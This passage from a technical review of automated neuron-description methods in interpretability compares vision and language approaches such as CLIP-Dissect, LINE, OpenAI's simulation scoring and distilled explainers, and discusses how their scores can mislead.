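SigLIP produced the labels for the winning method and also graded them, which could inflate the method's score. Some of the lead is probably real, because Linear Explanations with class labels also did well on the transformer, and crowd workers who rated five of the methods also ranked the SigLIP version first.

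Network Dissection's low scores may come more from its concepts than from its matching rule. Broden has few of the animal species that late layers of an ImageNet classifier distinguish. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection might do better on early layers or on scene classifiers. They also had to stretch the transformer's single activations into artificial grids, which the method was not designed for.

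Allowing several concepts raised the score of Linear Explanations with class labels to 0.29 on ResNet-50 and 0.32 on the transformer. INVERT's score rose to 0.23 on ResNet-50 but fell to 0.11 on the transformer. Compositional Explanations scored only 0.14 on ResNet-50 and 0.05 on the transformer, so a longer formula doesn't make up for an unsuitable list of concepts.

*LINE* (2026) has the newest comparison. On the generator-based test, its own method averaged an AUC of 0.95 over six models, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. For a quarter of the neurons, the best label was one that the method's language model had added to the initial list. This is some of the best evidence that fixed lists leave out useful concepts. But the initial list had only the 1,000 ImageNet class names. The list of 20,000 common words that Kopf and colleagues gave to CLIP-Dissect might have had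 fewer gaps.

The exact ranking is not very reliable. INVERT and the generator-based test come from overlapping teams, as do Linear Explanations and the 2025 comparison, and *LINE* tests its own method. In each case, the team's method came first on at least one main measure. The scores also vary with the set-up. For CLIP-Dissect on the late layers of an ImageNet ResNet-50, *LINE* reports a SigLIP correlation of 0.033, while Oikarinen and colleagues report 0.19. However, in both the 2024 and 2025 comparisons, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which use no human descriptions of neurons, described late-layer neurons better than MILAN did.

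### How much human work these methods rely on

All of these methods need human labels. Broden has about 565,000 image-concept pairs, excluding colours (calculated from its figures). Some of these are double-counted, since a cat's leg counts under both "cat" and "leg". Even so, Network Dissection relies on several times as many labels as the 60,000 descriptions behind MILAN, and drawing an outline usually takes more effort than writing a sentence. INVERT's 50,000 class labels took much less work.

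For a user, the important difference is that this work is already finished and serves many other purposes. The user pays for human work only when a concept is missing, and the price then depends on the method:

| Method | Human work done earlier | What the user supplies | To add a missing concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, Compositional Explanations | outlines of concepts | outlined images, such as Broden | outline it in at least ten images, Broden's minimum |
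| Network Dissection with a segmentation model | outlines that trained the segmentation model | unlabelled images | retrain the segmentation model |
| INVERT | class labels | images with class labels | mark which images show it |
| DeViL | captions | captioned images and a day of training per target model | find captions that mention it and retrain |
| CLIP-Dissect, Linear Explanations with SigLIP | text paired with images | unlabelled images and a word list | type the word |

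Typing a word takes by far the least work, but it only works if CLIP or SigLIP can recognise the concept. For example, a radiologist could add "spiculated edge" to the list for a mammogram classifier. If CLIP can't distinguish such an edge from any other, its similarities for that phrase will be mostly noise, and the method will choose another phrase that happens to match better. In such a field, INVERT may be the safer choice if specialists have already labelled the images for diagnosis, although it could name only the findings they recorded.

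## Asking a general-purpose model to write the description

Methods that match neurons with existing labels can only choose from the concepts in those labels, but a general-purpose language model can write its own description. Researchers put a neuron's exemplar set in a prompt, and the model writes the description that a human annotator would otherwise write, without any training on descriptions of neurons. Nobody has written reference descriptions for these neurons, so researchers need another way to check the model's descriptions, and much of the research on this approach is about how to score them.

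### Explain, simulate, score

The standard procedure for language models comes from OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator:

1. Give the explainer the neuron's exemplar set, with one token per line and its activation beside it. The explainer writes a short description.
2. Give the simulator the description and some new excerpts, without the activations. It predicts the activation on each token.
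3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the simulation score.

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the explainer received five excerpts of 64 tokens, but Atkinson and Feucht report 20 excerpts.

If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the simulated one, and bars denote averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

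Take a neuron that fires on "stop" only after "don't", and an excerpt of five tokens, with invented activations:

| | Don't | stop | at | that | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Simulated from "'stop' after 'don't'" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 2, and those simulated from the first description average 4. The products of their deviations from these averages add up to 50. The squared deviations add up to 62 for the real activations and 120 for the simulated ones, so the score is $50/\sqrt{62 \times 120} = 0.58$. The second description scores $70/\sqrt{62 \times 80} = 0.99$. The score depends only on the pattern of the simulated values, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

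The broad description scores lower here only because "stop" occurs twice. If the excerpt had been "Don't stop at that corner", both descriptions would have scored 0.99.

OpenAI also used a more demanding test, ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the target model runs, and measures how much the model's predictions of the next token change. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

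$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,[\text{JSD}(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x\,[\text{JSD}(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x))]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output for text $x$. The other two outputs come from setting neuron $n$ to its simulated activations $s(x)$ or to its average activation $\mu$. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than using $\mu$ scores 0. This test takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI found correlation a reasonable substitute, so most of the published scores are correlations.

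### Low scores for most neurons

According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of the GPT-2 descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* puts that number at about 1,700, or 0.6%. Most of these neurons were not very interesting.

The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* reports an average of 0.121 with OpenAI's prompt for a random sample of 480 neurons from all 48 layers. That experiment used GPT-4 as the explainer but a weaker model, GPT-3.5, as the simulator, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

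A low score can mean that the description is wrong, that the simulator applied it badly, or that no short description would fit the neuron. To investigate the last possibility, OpenAI looked for directions that are easier to describe than single neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated. In layer 10, this raised the average score from 0.147 to 0.718. The explainer and simulator evidently worked well for some directions, so many of the low scores are probably due to neurons that are hard to describe briefly.

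GPT-4's descriptions of neurons were worse than those written by human contractors. The gap seems to have narrowed since. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that descriptions by two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about as well as human ones. However, the models were describing sparse autoencoder features, which tend to be easier to describe than neurons. The human comparison was also small. According to a July 2024 blog post by the research group EleutherAI about an early version of this work, one of its own researchers described 35 features, while the models described 350.

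### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so OpenAI also made 19 neuron puzzles. Each consists of text with invented activations that follow a rule chosen in advance. An explainer should be able to state the rule from the text and activations.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* compared five versions of the prompt on the puzzles. The researchers turned each answer and the correct rule into vectors and calculated their cosine similarity. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the averages ranged from 0.856 for OpenAI's prompt to 0.866 for the best alternative. With GPT-3.5, they ranged from 0.841 to 0.851. With only 19 puzzles, such small differences are weak evidence that one prompt is better than another, and the similarity doesn't measure how many puzzles the models solved.

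Atkinson and Feucht describe a larger test of this kind for another method, SASC (Summarize and Score). A language model summarises the short phrases that most strongly activate a unit, then writes new text to test the summary. The researchers built artificial units that respond to a known property, such as sarcasm or a connection with mathematics. SASC identified 88% of the properties, but only about 67% when the researchers limited the available text or added a lot of noise. Even the 88% may be optimistic for real neurons, because the text came from the dataset used to define the properties.

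### Are the descriptions too broad?

Huang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's highest-scoring neuron descriptions are accurate. They interpreted a description to mean that the neuron fires on everything the description covers and on nothing else. They chose 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8 and looked for two kinds of error.

To find inputs that a description wrongly includes, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence containing each. To find inputs that the description wrongly leaves out, they searched a large text collection for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. They checked these sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

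The descriptions were often too broad. Their precision was 0.64, so the neurons failed to fire on about a third of the inputs that matched their descriptions. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week did not fire on "Thursday" in one test sentence. The descriptions were at least as often too narrow. Their recall was 0.50, so they covered only half of the inputs on which the neurons fired. Among these 300 neurons, descriptions with higher simulation scores did not do better on this test (the correlation was −0.1).

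How can a description score above 0.8 and still be this inaccurate? Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten excerpts, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. The mistake lowers the score only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a share $q$ of all excerpts do, the chance of this is

$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q$$

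With $q$ at one in a thousand, it is 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the faulty description can get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, which makes the descriptions look worse because faint responses counted as much as the strong ones GPT-4 had worked from. This could explain some of the low recall but not the low precision, since with a stricter threshold even fewer inputs would count as making the neurons fire.

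The researchers also tested whether the neurons affect the model as their descriptions suggest. If a neuron represents years, for example, a model that correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" should give a different year when the neuron's activation is replaced with the one it has for another date. They swapped activations this way on several tasks and found little or none of the predicted effect.

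### Cheaper scores that also test for false alarms

One response to this objection is to test descriptions on more text that doesn't activate the neuron or feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (ICML 2025) treats a description as a rule for separating excerpts that activate a feature from those that don't. Sparse autoencoder features are inactive on nearly all text, so predicting when a feature is active matters more than predicting exactly how strongly.

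The paper introduces four scores based on this idea. The table compares them with simulation, which needs far more text in its prompts. The last column gives the rank correlation with human ratings of 81 descriptions.

| Score | What the scoring model has to do | Input tokens for 100 excerpts | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predict the activation on every token | 104,900 to 496,900 | 0.60 |
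| Fuzzing | decide whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature | 19,600 | 0.69 |
| Detection | decide whether an excerpt activates the feature at all | 17,000 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | turn the description and excerpts into vectors and compare them | 4,000 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | predict the excerpt's words, with the description as a hint | – | 0.34 |

The lower figure for simulation applies when the simulator predicts all the activations at once. This requires the probabilities that the simulator assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide. Without them, the simulator has to produce its predictions one token at a time.

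*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* recommends using fuzzing and detection together because they expose different mistakes. The description "the word 'stop'" would do well on fuzzing for the "don't stop" neuron, since "stop" is the token that activates it. It should do worse on detection if the test includes sentences such as "the bus stop was empty". For people on a small budget, the embedding score can at least separate very bad descriptions from plausible ones.

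Fuzzing's lead in the last column is not evidence that it is best at detecting overly broad descriptions. The raters judged how well a description related to particular excerpts, apparently ones that activated the feature, so they had little chance to notice when the description also fit text that did not activate it.

Randomly chosen inactive excerpts don't solve the "2001" problem either. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of 100 excerpts does is only about 9.5%, and a single mistake among 200 test excerpts would hardly change the score. EleutherAI's blog post therefore proposes taking counterexamples from features whose directions are similar to that of the feature being tested. For the description "years 2000 and 2001", a feature for the year 2001 would be ideal. The researchers had not yet accounted for similar features being active on the same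 text, so they left those results in an appendix.

They also had a language model write ten new sentences that fit each description, a test similar to the precision test by Huang and colleagues. A significant fraction of the features did not activate on their sentences. Some descriptions may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples.

For features that are easier to recognise by their effects, the paper adds intervention scoring. This method strengthens a feature while the target model writes, then measures how much the resulting text raises the probability a second model assigns to the description. One feature made the model write words about reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple common theme. On average, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores, so some descriptions may seem to fail because they are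 based on the text that activates the feature rather than on its effects.

These methods address much of the objection to OpenAI's scoring. However, the newer studies discussed here did not repeat the precision and recall test on their own descriptions, so it is not known how much more accurate the descriptions have become by that standard.

### Which excerpts to show and how to mark them

When the model is given only the excerpts with the strongest activations, it writes specific descriptions that fit strong activations well but miss many weaker ones. This may be another reason for the low recall of OpenAI's descriptions. Descriptions based on excerpts sampled from the whole range of activations score better on average on fuzzing and detection, but some are too broad to be informative.

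For most purposes, it is better to start with excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths, because users normally want to know when a feature is active, not only when it is most active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses 40 excerpts of 32 tokens by default. Features that depend on longer passages need more context, and according to the paper, its method is unlikely to describe them well.

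Some additions to the prompt don't help much. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made no significant difference in that paper, and in EleutherAI's earlier experiments it led to vaguer descriptions. Listing the words that a feature makes more likely did not raise average scores, although it helped Llama recognise one feature that promotes "she" and "her" when the activating excerpts gave no clue.

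OpenAI's format for activations is hard for people to read and takes up about four times as many tokens as the text itself. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* compares it with four shorter formats, which mark only the tokens in roughly the top 10% of activations. Five of the researchers rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them:

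| Format | Tokens per prompt | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| every token with its activation (OpenAI) | 2,338 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| plain text, then a list of the strongest tokens | 959 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| brackets around the strongest tokens | 886 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| brackets and a list | 1,032 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| brackets and a list with activations | 1,360 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

The format mattered a lot for GPT-3.5, but the differences for GPT-4 were not statistically significant. Current models are much more capable than either, so the main reason to use a short format now is probably to save tokens or make room for more excerpts.

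Even with GPT-4, the format could change the description of an individual neuron. The project page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* shows a neuron that GPT-4 connected with the letters "amy", mostly at the end of words, when given four of the formats. With brackets alone, it wrote "adjectives related to texture", perhaps because the excerpts contained words like "creamy". Running two formats and comparing the answers would be an easy way to find such cases.

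### Describing vision neurons with captions and generated images

For images, Describe-and-Dissect combines several existing models without training any of them. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* introduces the method, which has three steps.

First, it crops the active regions from the pictures that activate the neuron most and adds these crops to the probe images, so the collection contains both whole scenes and details. Second, BLIP, an image captioner, describes each of the most activating images separately, and GPT-3.5 uses the captions to write five candidate descriptions of what most of them have in common. GPT-3.5 receives only the captions, so anything they omit is lost.

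The third step tests the candidates on new images. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes ten pictures for each of the five candidates, and the target model processes all 50. The method ranks the pictures by the neuron's activation and favours candidates whose pictures rank near the top. It also factors in how similar the generated pictures are to the neuron's real exemplars, as measured by CLIP. This should make it less likely to choose a candidate whose pictures activate the neuron for an unrelated reason.

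For the grass neuron, the model might use the captions to propose the candidates "green grass" and "cows in a field". Pictures of plain lawns would activate the neuron only weakly, so the second candidate should fit better.

Crowd workers compared Describe-and-Dissect with three older methods on two networks, giving 3,000 ratings in total:

| Method | Average rating (1–5), ResNet-50 | Chosen as best, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best, ResNet-18 |
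|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 51% | 55% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23% | 19% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13% | 13% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 13% | 13% |

The lead is large, but the workers saw only the ten images that activated each neuron most, taken from Describe-and-Dissect's own collection.

Most of the gain came from the captions and the summary. In a separate study of 200 neurons, the third step raised the average rating only from 3.84 to 3.97, and it made no difference in the first layer. Since workers saw only images from the exemplar set, their ratings may understate the value of testing candidates on new images.

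The method can also fail badly on images other than everyday photographs. It labelled 42% of the neurons in one layer of a satellite-image classifier "fishing". Deleting them all did not change the accuracy on any of the ten classes. The paper concludes that these neurons are irrelevant to the task. They may have been almost inactive, in which case their strongest exemplars would mean little and the label would be accidental.

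### Proposing a concept, testing it and trying again

Describe-and-Dissect tests its candidates once. LINE uses the results to propose better ones. It begins with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Then it repeats these steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the concepts and scores on the scoreboard and proposes a new concept.
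2. An image generator makes five varied pictures of it.
3. The target model processes the pictures, and the neuron's average activation becomes the concept's score.
4. The concept joins the scoreboard with its score.

After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept based on the three best ones. LINE returns whichever concept has the highest score. For one neuron, the initial scoreboard included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop later produced "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. The more general concept proposed at the end, "table-based exercise", scored lower.

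In the comparison mentioned in the previous section, LINE had a clear lead on images from a generator. That comparison also included Describe-and-Dissect, but a software bug affected its results on the two transformers. These are the averages for the four convolutional networks only (calculated):

| Method | AUC on generated images | Correlation with SigLIP's estimates on real images |
|---|---|---|
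| LINE | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.83 | 0.058 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 0.033 |

On real images, LINE's advantage over Describe-and-Dissect disappears. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) introduced the SigLIP test, which includes images that activate the neuron weakly or not at all, while LINE searches for concepts that activate it as strongly as possible. Both methods did better than the two that choose descriptions from a list, but none of these short descriptions predicted the neurons' activations well across the whole dataset.

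LINE may also benefit from using the same image generator as the test. When its researchers switched LINE to a different generator, its AUC fell but stayed above the other methods', so the shared generator explains only part of its lead.

The loop depends on a reasonable starting point. *LINE* reports that, for a neuron that responded to graduation clothing, the initial class names were unrelated to the right concept and the search never found it. Generating images takes 88% of the computing time. In a run of 20 rounds, the scores improved quickly for the first five or so, then steadily until about round 15. Ten rounds are therefore a compromise, and someone with only a few important neurons to describe could reasonably use more.

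MAIA, the earlier system that edits images to test its guesses, did well on artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known. Atkinson and Feucht report that human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to those written by people. LINE has fewer tools than MAIA, but its scoreboard makes it easier to see how it reached an answer.

### One description or several

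A search for the strongest activation can find one meaning of a polysemantic neuron and miss the others. LINE's scoreboard partly solves this because users can keep several high-scoring concepts instead of only the best. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes separating the meanings central to its method for language models.

GPT-4o first writes deliberately inclusive descriptions from the strongest excerpts, then splits them into statements that each name one condition. A clustering program groups similar statements, and each group counts as one meaning. Finally, GPT-4o receives the earlier descriptions of a meaning with their scores and writes eight new candidates. A simulator fine-tuned for this task scores them, and the best one goes into the next round. Further gains were small after about five rounds.

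Liu and colleagues applied this to 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The loop raised the simulation score in every layer, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama and from 0.489 to 0.589 in layer 5 of Qwen.

These gains of about 0.05 to 0.10 are relative to NeuronScope without the loop, so they measure the value of refinement, not of having several descriptions. They may be somewhat too high, because the method tries up to 40 candidates (five rounds of eight) and one could score well by chance. Liu and colleagues use held-out text both to guide the loop and to report the score. If they used the same excerpts for both, some of the improvement would be due to chance.

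The number of meanings is doubtful too. In one example, an earlier method had described a neuron as responding to certain US university towns. NeuronScope gave it three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town in the world. Rolla is one of those university towns, so the first two descriptions are special cases of the third, not separate meanings. The third is also so broad that a neuron responding only to a few American towns would not match it most of the time.

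A user can start by generating one description in a single pass and testing it on excerpts from the whole range of activations. If the description fits some of the excerpts that strongly activate the neuron well and others not at all, the neuron probably needs several descriptions. If it roughly fits all of them but also covers text on which the neuron is inactive, repeatedly revising it with such text as counterexamples is more likely to help. OpenAI found in 2023 that asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and showing it the neuron's activations on them raised the scores of its revised descriptions.

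## Training an explainer on machine-written descriptions

Methods that search for a good description, such as NeuronScope by Liu and colleagues, must repeat the search for every neuron. Choi and colleagues searched for good descriptions of only a sample of neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained an explainer on the best ones so that it would write good descriptions more often. MILAN also trained an explainer on descriptions of a sample of neurons, but humans wrote those descriptions.

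### Writing many descriptions and keeping the best

The researchers collected chats and web text, cut them into excerpts of at most 95 tokens, and divided the collection into three equal parts: one for finding exemplars, one for choosing between descriptions and one for a final test. For each neuron, they treated the most positive and the most negative activations separately and followed these steps:

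1. Find the excerpts in the first part of the collection with the strongest activations.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, for a description $k$ separate times. Each prompt contains 10 to 20 of the exemplars, with the most active tokens marked, and one solved example from OpenAI's neuron puzzles.
3. Calculate each description's simulation score on 25 excerpts from the second part, 20 with the strongest activations and five chosen at random.
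4. Keep the description with the highest score.
5. Train a new explainer to produce that description from the exemplars.

The effect of selection is clearest for the neuron mentioned earlier whose exemplars, in several languages, share only the letters "ab". These are five of its candidate descriptions, slightly shortened:

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| specific delimited terms, particularly technical words | 0.04 |
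| specific capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "НАБ" | **0.86** |
| terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality, such as "stable" | 0.08 |

A single description would score 0.25 on average (calculated) and would probably be misleading. The last candidate is based on the meaning of "stable", but only two of the word's letters matter. The first candidate seems to describe the marks that the researchers put around the active tokens. MILAN's instructions prevented this mistake by forbidding any mention of highlighted regions.

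With selection, only one of the explainer's attempts at describing a neuron has to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 67% of the time with five attempts and 99.6% of the time with 25. Real attempts are not independent because they all use the same exemplars, so some neurons never get a good description.

Selecting from 25 candidates also requires that the candidates differ, so Choi and colleagues varied the number of exemplars and the solved example from one prompt to the next. Adding more solved examples lowered the scores, and so did asking the model to reason before answering. They suspect that both changes made the candidates more alike. But this can't fully explain the effect of the solved examples, because adding more of them also lowered the score when the model wrote only one description.

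### A simulator that needs good descriptions to learn from

Twenty-five candidate descriptions for each sign of every neuron's activation add up to about 23 million descriptions to score (calculated). OpenAI's prompted simulator was too slow, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read a description and an excerpt and predict the neuron's activation on each token as a whole number from 0 to 10. One training example pairs the description "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications" with the excerpt "Submissions are due September 1st" and the neuron's real activation on each token.

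A simulator trained on a wrong description learns the wrong link between descriptions and activations. If the neuron in this example fired on the names of months, the simulator would learn that "deadlines" means a high activation on "September" and none on "due". The simulator therefore needs accurate descriptions to learn from, but the researchers needed a simulator to find out which descriptions were accurate. Having people write accurate descriptions would have been expensive.

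They solved the problem by training two simulators:

- For the first, they took 2,000 random neurons and another 109 with descriptions that mention the special markers used to structure a chat. With two signs per neuron and 25 excerpts per sign, this gave about 105,000 training examples. They paired each excerpt with a description chosen at random from the neuron's candidates, whether good or bad.
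- For the second, they used the first simulator to rank the candidates for 2,000 new neurons. They paired only the best description of each with five of its excerpts, which gives about 20,000 examples if they used both signs (calculated).

A simulator can learn from unranked descriptions, probably because correct descriptions connect words with activations consistently, while wrong ones are wrong in many different ways. The errors probably make the first simulator's predictions vary too little, but this does little harm because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions.

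The simulators could, however, learn mistakes that GPT-4o-mini makes regularly. Suppose it usually describes neurons that fire on letter patterns as if they responded to a topic. The training examples would then consistently pair the wrong words with the activations, and the first simulator could learn that this is what those words mean. The second simulator would then learn the error from the first one's ranking. Nothing in the procedure would correct it, because neither stage uses human descriptions.

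### Distilling the explainer twice

Training a model on another model's selected outputs is called distillation. Choi and colleagues did this twice:

| Explainer | Descriptions it learned from | Neurons in its training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | none | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | best of 50 from the prompted version | 2,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | best of 25 from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | 8,000 |

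The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini was trained on about 4,000 descriptions, two for each neuron, and then wrote the published descriptions of all the model's neurons. The Llama explainer scored slightly higher, but the researchers could produce descriptions faster with GPT-4o-mini because they had few graphics processors. Transluce, the non-profit where Choi and colleagues did this work, has published the weights of the Llama explainer and the simulator, so other researchers can use both without training their own.

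To see how much each extra sample helps, the researchers measured the average score of the best description for different values of $k$. The scores followed a power law that levels off, which one can write as

$$s(k) = s_\infty - a\,k^{-b}$$

where $s_\infty$ is the score that the curve approaches and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. Each doubling of $k$ removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to $s_\infty$. If $b$ were 0.5, for example, that fraction would be 29%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few samples. A curve fitted to values of $k$ up to 25 also predicted the average scores for 26 to 50 samples well, so a researcher can test a small number of samples and then decide whether more are worth the cost.

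The untuned GPT-4o-mini would need 150 samples to match what the fine-tuned version achieves with 50. The 150 is probably an extrapolation, since the fit was tested only up to 50 samples. The fitted curves for the fine-tuned models also level off at higher scores, which suggests that they write some descriptions that the untuned model hardly ever would. The second distillation, from GPT-4o-mini to Llama, helped much less than the first.

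The researchers seem to have used the same fine-tuned simulator to choose the training descriptions and to measure these gains. The explainers may therefore have learned to find better descriptions, to use wording that this simulator scores higher, or both.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence that an explainer can improve on the labels it learned from. Its explainers were trained on labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of machine-written feature descriptions. They receive a feature's direction instead of its exemplars, but the labels have the same weakness as Choi and colleagues' descriptions. On held-out features, one explainer scored 0.451 and the Neuronpedia labels scored 0.433, according to a simulator trained with Choi and colleagues' method. As with MILAN, training on many labels probably averages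 out some of the mistakes in individual ones.

Li and colleagues also examined 100 outputs that a language model had judged completely unlike the Neuronpedia label. They attributed 43.5% of these disagreements to poor labels and only about 27% to clear mistakes by the explainer. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". Its label mentioned technical terms about computation, while the explainer correctly wrote that the feature responds to comparisons and contrasts. We can't estimate how common bad labels are in the whole database from this sample, because it contains only the worst disagreements. Still, the results suggest that low similarity to machine-written labels is weak evidence against an explainer.

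### The comparison with a human expert

Choi and colleagues compared their explainer's descriptions with those of an expert, the co-author whose working time gave the earlier cost estimate. They used 100 random neurons from all layers and one activation sign for each. The expert could not see the explainer's descriptions, and revised their own after checking how they scored on the second part of the collection. Choi and colleagues then kept the best description from the expert and the best from the explainer, and scored both again on the third part.

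| Simulator | Explainer's average score | Expert's average score | Neurons on which the explainer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The fine-tuned simulator might have favoured the explainer because it had learned from descriptions by a similar explainer, so the researchers repeated the test with a simulator that had no such training. The explainer still scored higher, but the evidence for a difference was much weaker ($p = 0.02$, compared with $p = 4 \times 10^{-9}$).

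Even with the second simulator, the comparison is still unequal. The explainer had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the expert averaged three. The explainer was also trained on descriptions selected for their high scores. A fairer test would give both the same number of attempts, but the published results don't include one.

A more basic limitation is that both sets of descriptions were scored by machine, and nobody read them to see which gave a better understanding of the neurons. For example, one neuron responds to text about reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. The explainer described it as "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", with three examples, and scored 0.83. The expert also named reinforcement learning, listed more examples and scored 0.74. This difference is larger than the explainer's average lead, yet most readers would learn the same thing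 from either description.

The explainer and the expert tended to score high on the same neurons and low on the same neurons. This suggests that the same neurons are hard to describe for both the simulator and people. Choi and colleagues regard it as a good sign, but not a guarantee, that the simulator matches human preferences. The experiment supports the claim that a language model can predict activations at least as well from the explainer's descriptions as from an expert's. It leaves open whether a person could do the same.

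### How the score and human understanding can drift apart

Fine-tuning can teach the simulator associations that no reader would share. Suppose GPT-4o-mini often writes "specific terms" when it can't find a pattern in a neuron's activations, and many of these neurons happen to fire on the first word of a sentence. The simulator could learn to predict a high activation on the first word whenever a description contains "specific terms". This empty phrase would then score well, selection would keep it, and the next explainer would learn to write it, which would raise scores while making the descriptions less informative to readers.

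Choi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose having people predict activations from descriptions, then training the simulator on those predictions. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of the field, raises a similar objection to every simulator built on a language model, since a high score may come from the simulator's ability to recognise patterns rather than from a good description.

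Few studies have tested this directly. The human ratings in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* agreed moderately with simulation scores, but that simulator was not fine-tuned and so had less opportunity to learn a private code. Li and colleagues compared a human annotator with the language model that judges whether two descriptions are alike. The two had the same preference in 64 of 100 comparisons and opposite preferences in three, but this did not test whether a person would predict the same activations as the simulator.

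Choosing the best of many descriptions can also inflate its score by chance, as with NeuronScope. For 100 random neurons, the best of 25 descriptions scored on average 0.04 lower on new excerpts. If all 25 were equally good, normally distributed scoring errors with a standard deviation of only 0.02 would be enough to produce a gap of about this size. With 50 descriptions, the gap would grow only to 0.045. The comparison with the expert avoids this problem by using new excerpts, but most of the other scores that Choi and colleagues report are probably a little too high.

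A larger problem is that the method mostly leaves out weaker activations. The explainer is given only the strongest exemplars, and 20 of the 25 excerpts used for scoring are also among the strongest. A description can therefore get a high score without covering the neuron's moderate activations. The other five excerpts are random, as in OpenAI's test, so they seldom reveal that a description is too broad.

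This affected people who used the descriptions. Choi and colleagues built an interface for finding and changing the neurons behind a model's behaviour, and its users came across "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. In other cases, the behaviour under study depended on activations below the range that the descriptions cover. The researchers say their method could easily include excerpts with weaker activations, but they left this for later. Anyone who repeats the work should probably make this change first, because the explainer will learn any errors that the scoring doesn't penalise.

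### Learning from bad descriptions as well as good ones

Choi and colleagues train only on the best description and discard the rest. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, also use a rejected one. Their explainer describes sparse autoencoder features and, like Li and colleagues' explainers, receives the feature's direction instead of its exemplars. It begins by learning from 10,000 to 40,000 Neuronpedia labels, depending on the target model and layer. Then it goes through these steps for several thousand other features:

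1. The explainer writes six candidate descriptions.
2. Another language model writes four short texts to match each candidate.
3. The target model processes the texts, and the feature's highest activation on any of the four becomes the candidate's score.
4. The candidate with the highest score becomes the preferred description. The rejected one is normally the best of those that score at least 15% lower, so that it is plausible but worse.
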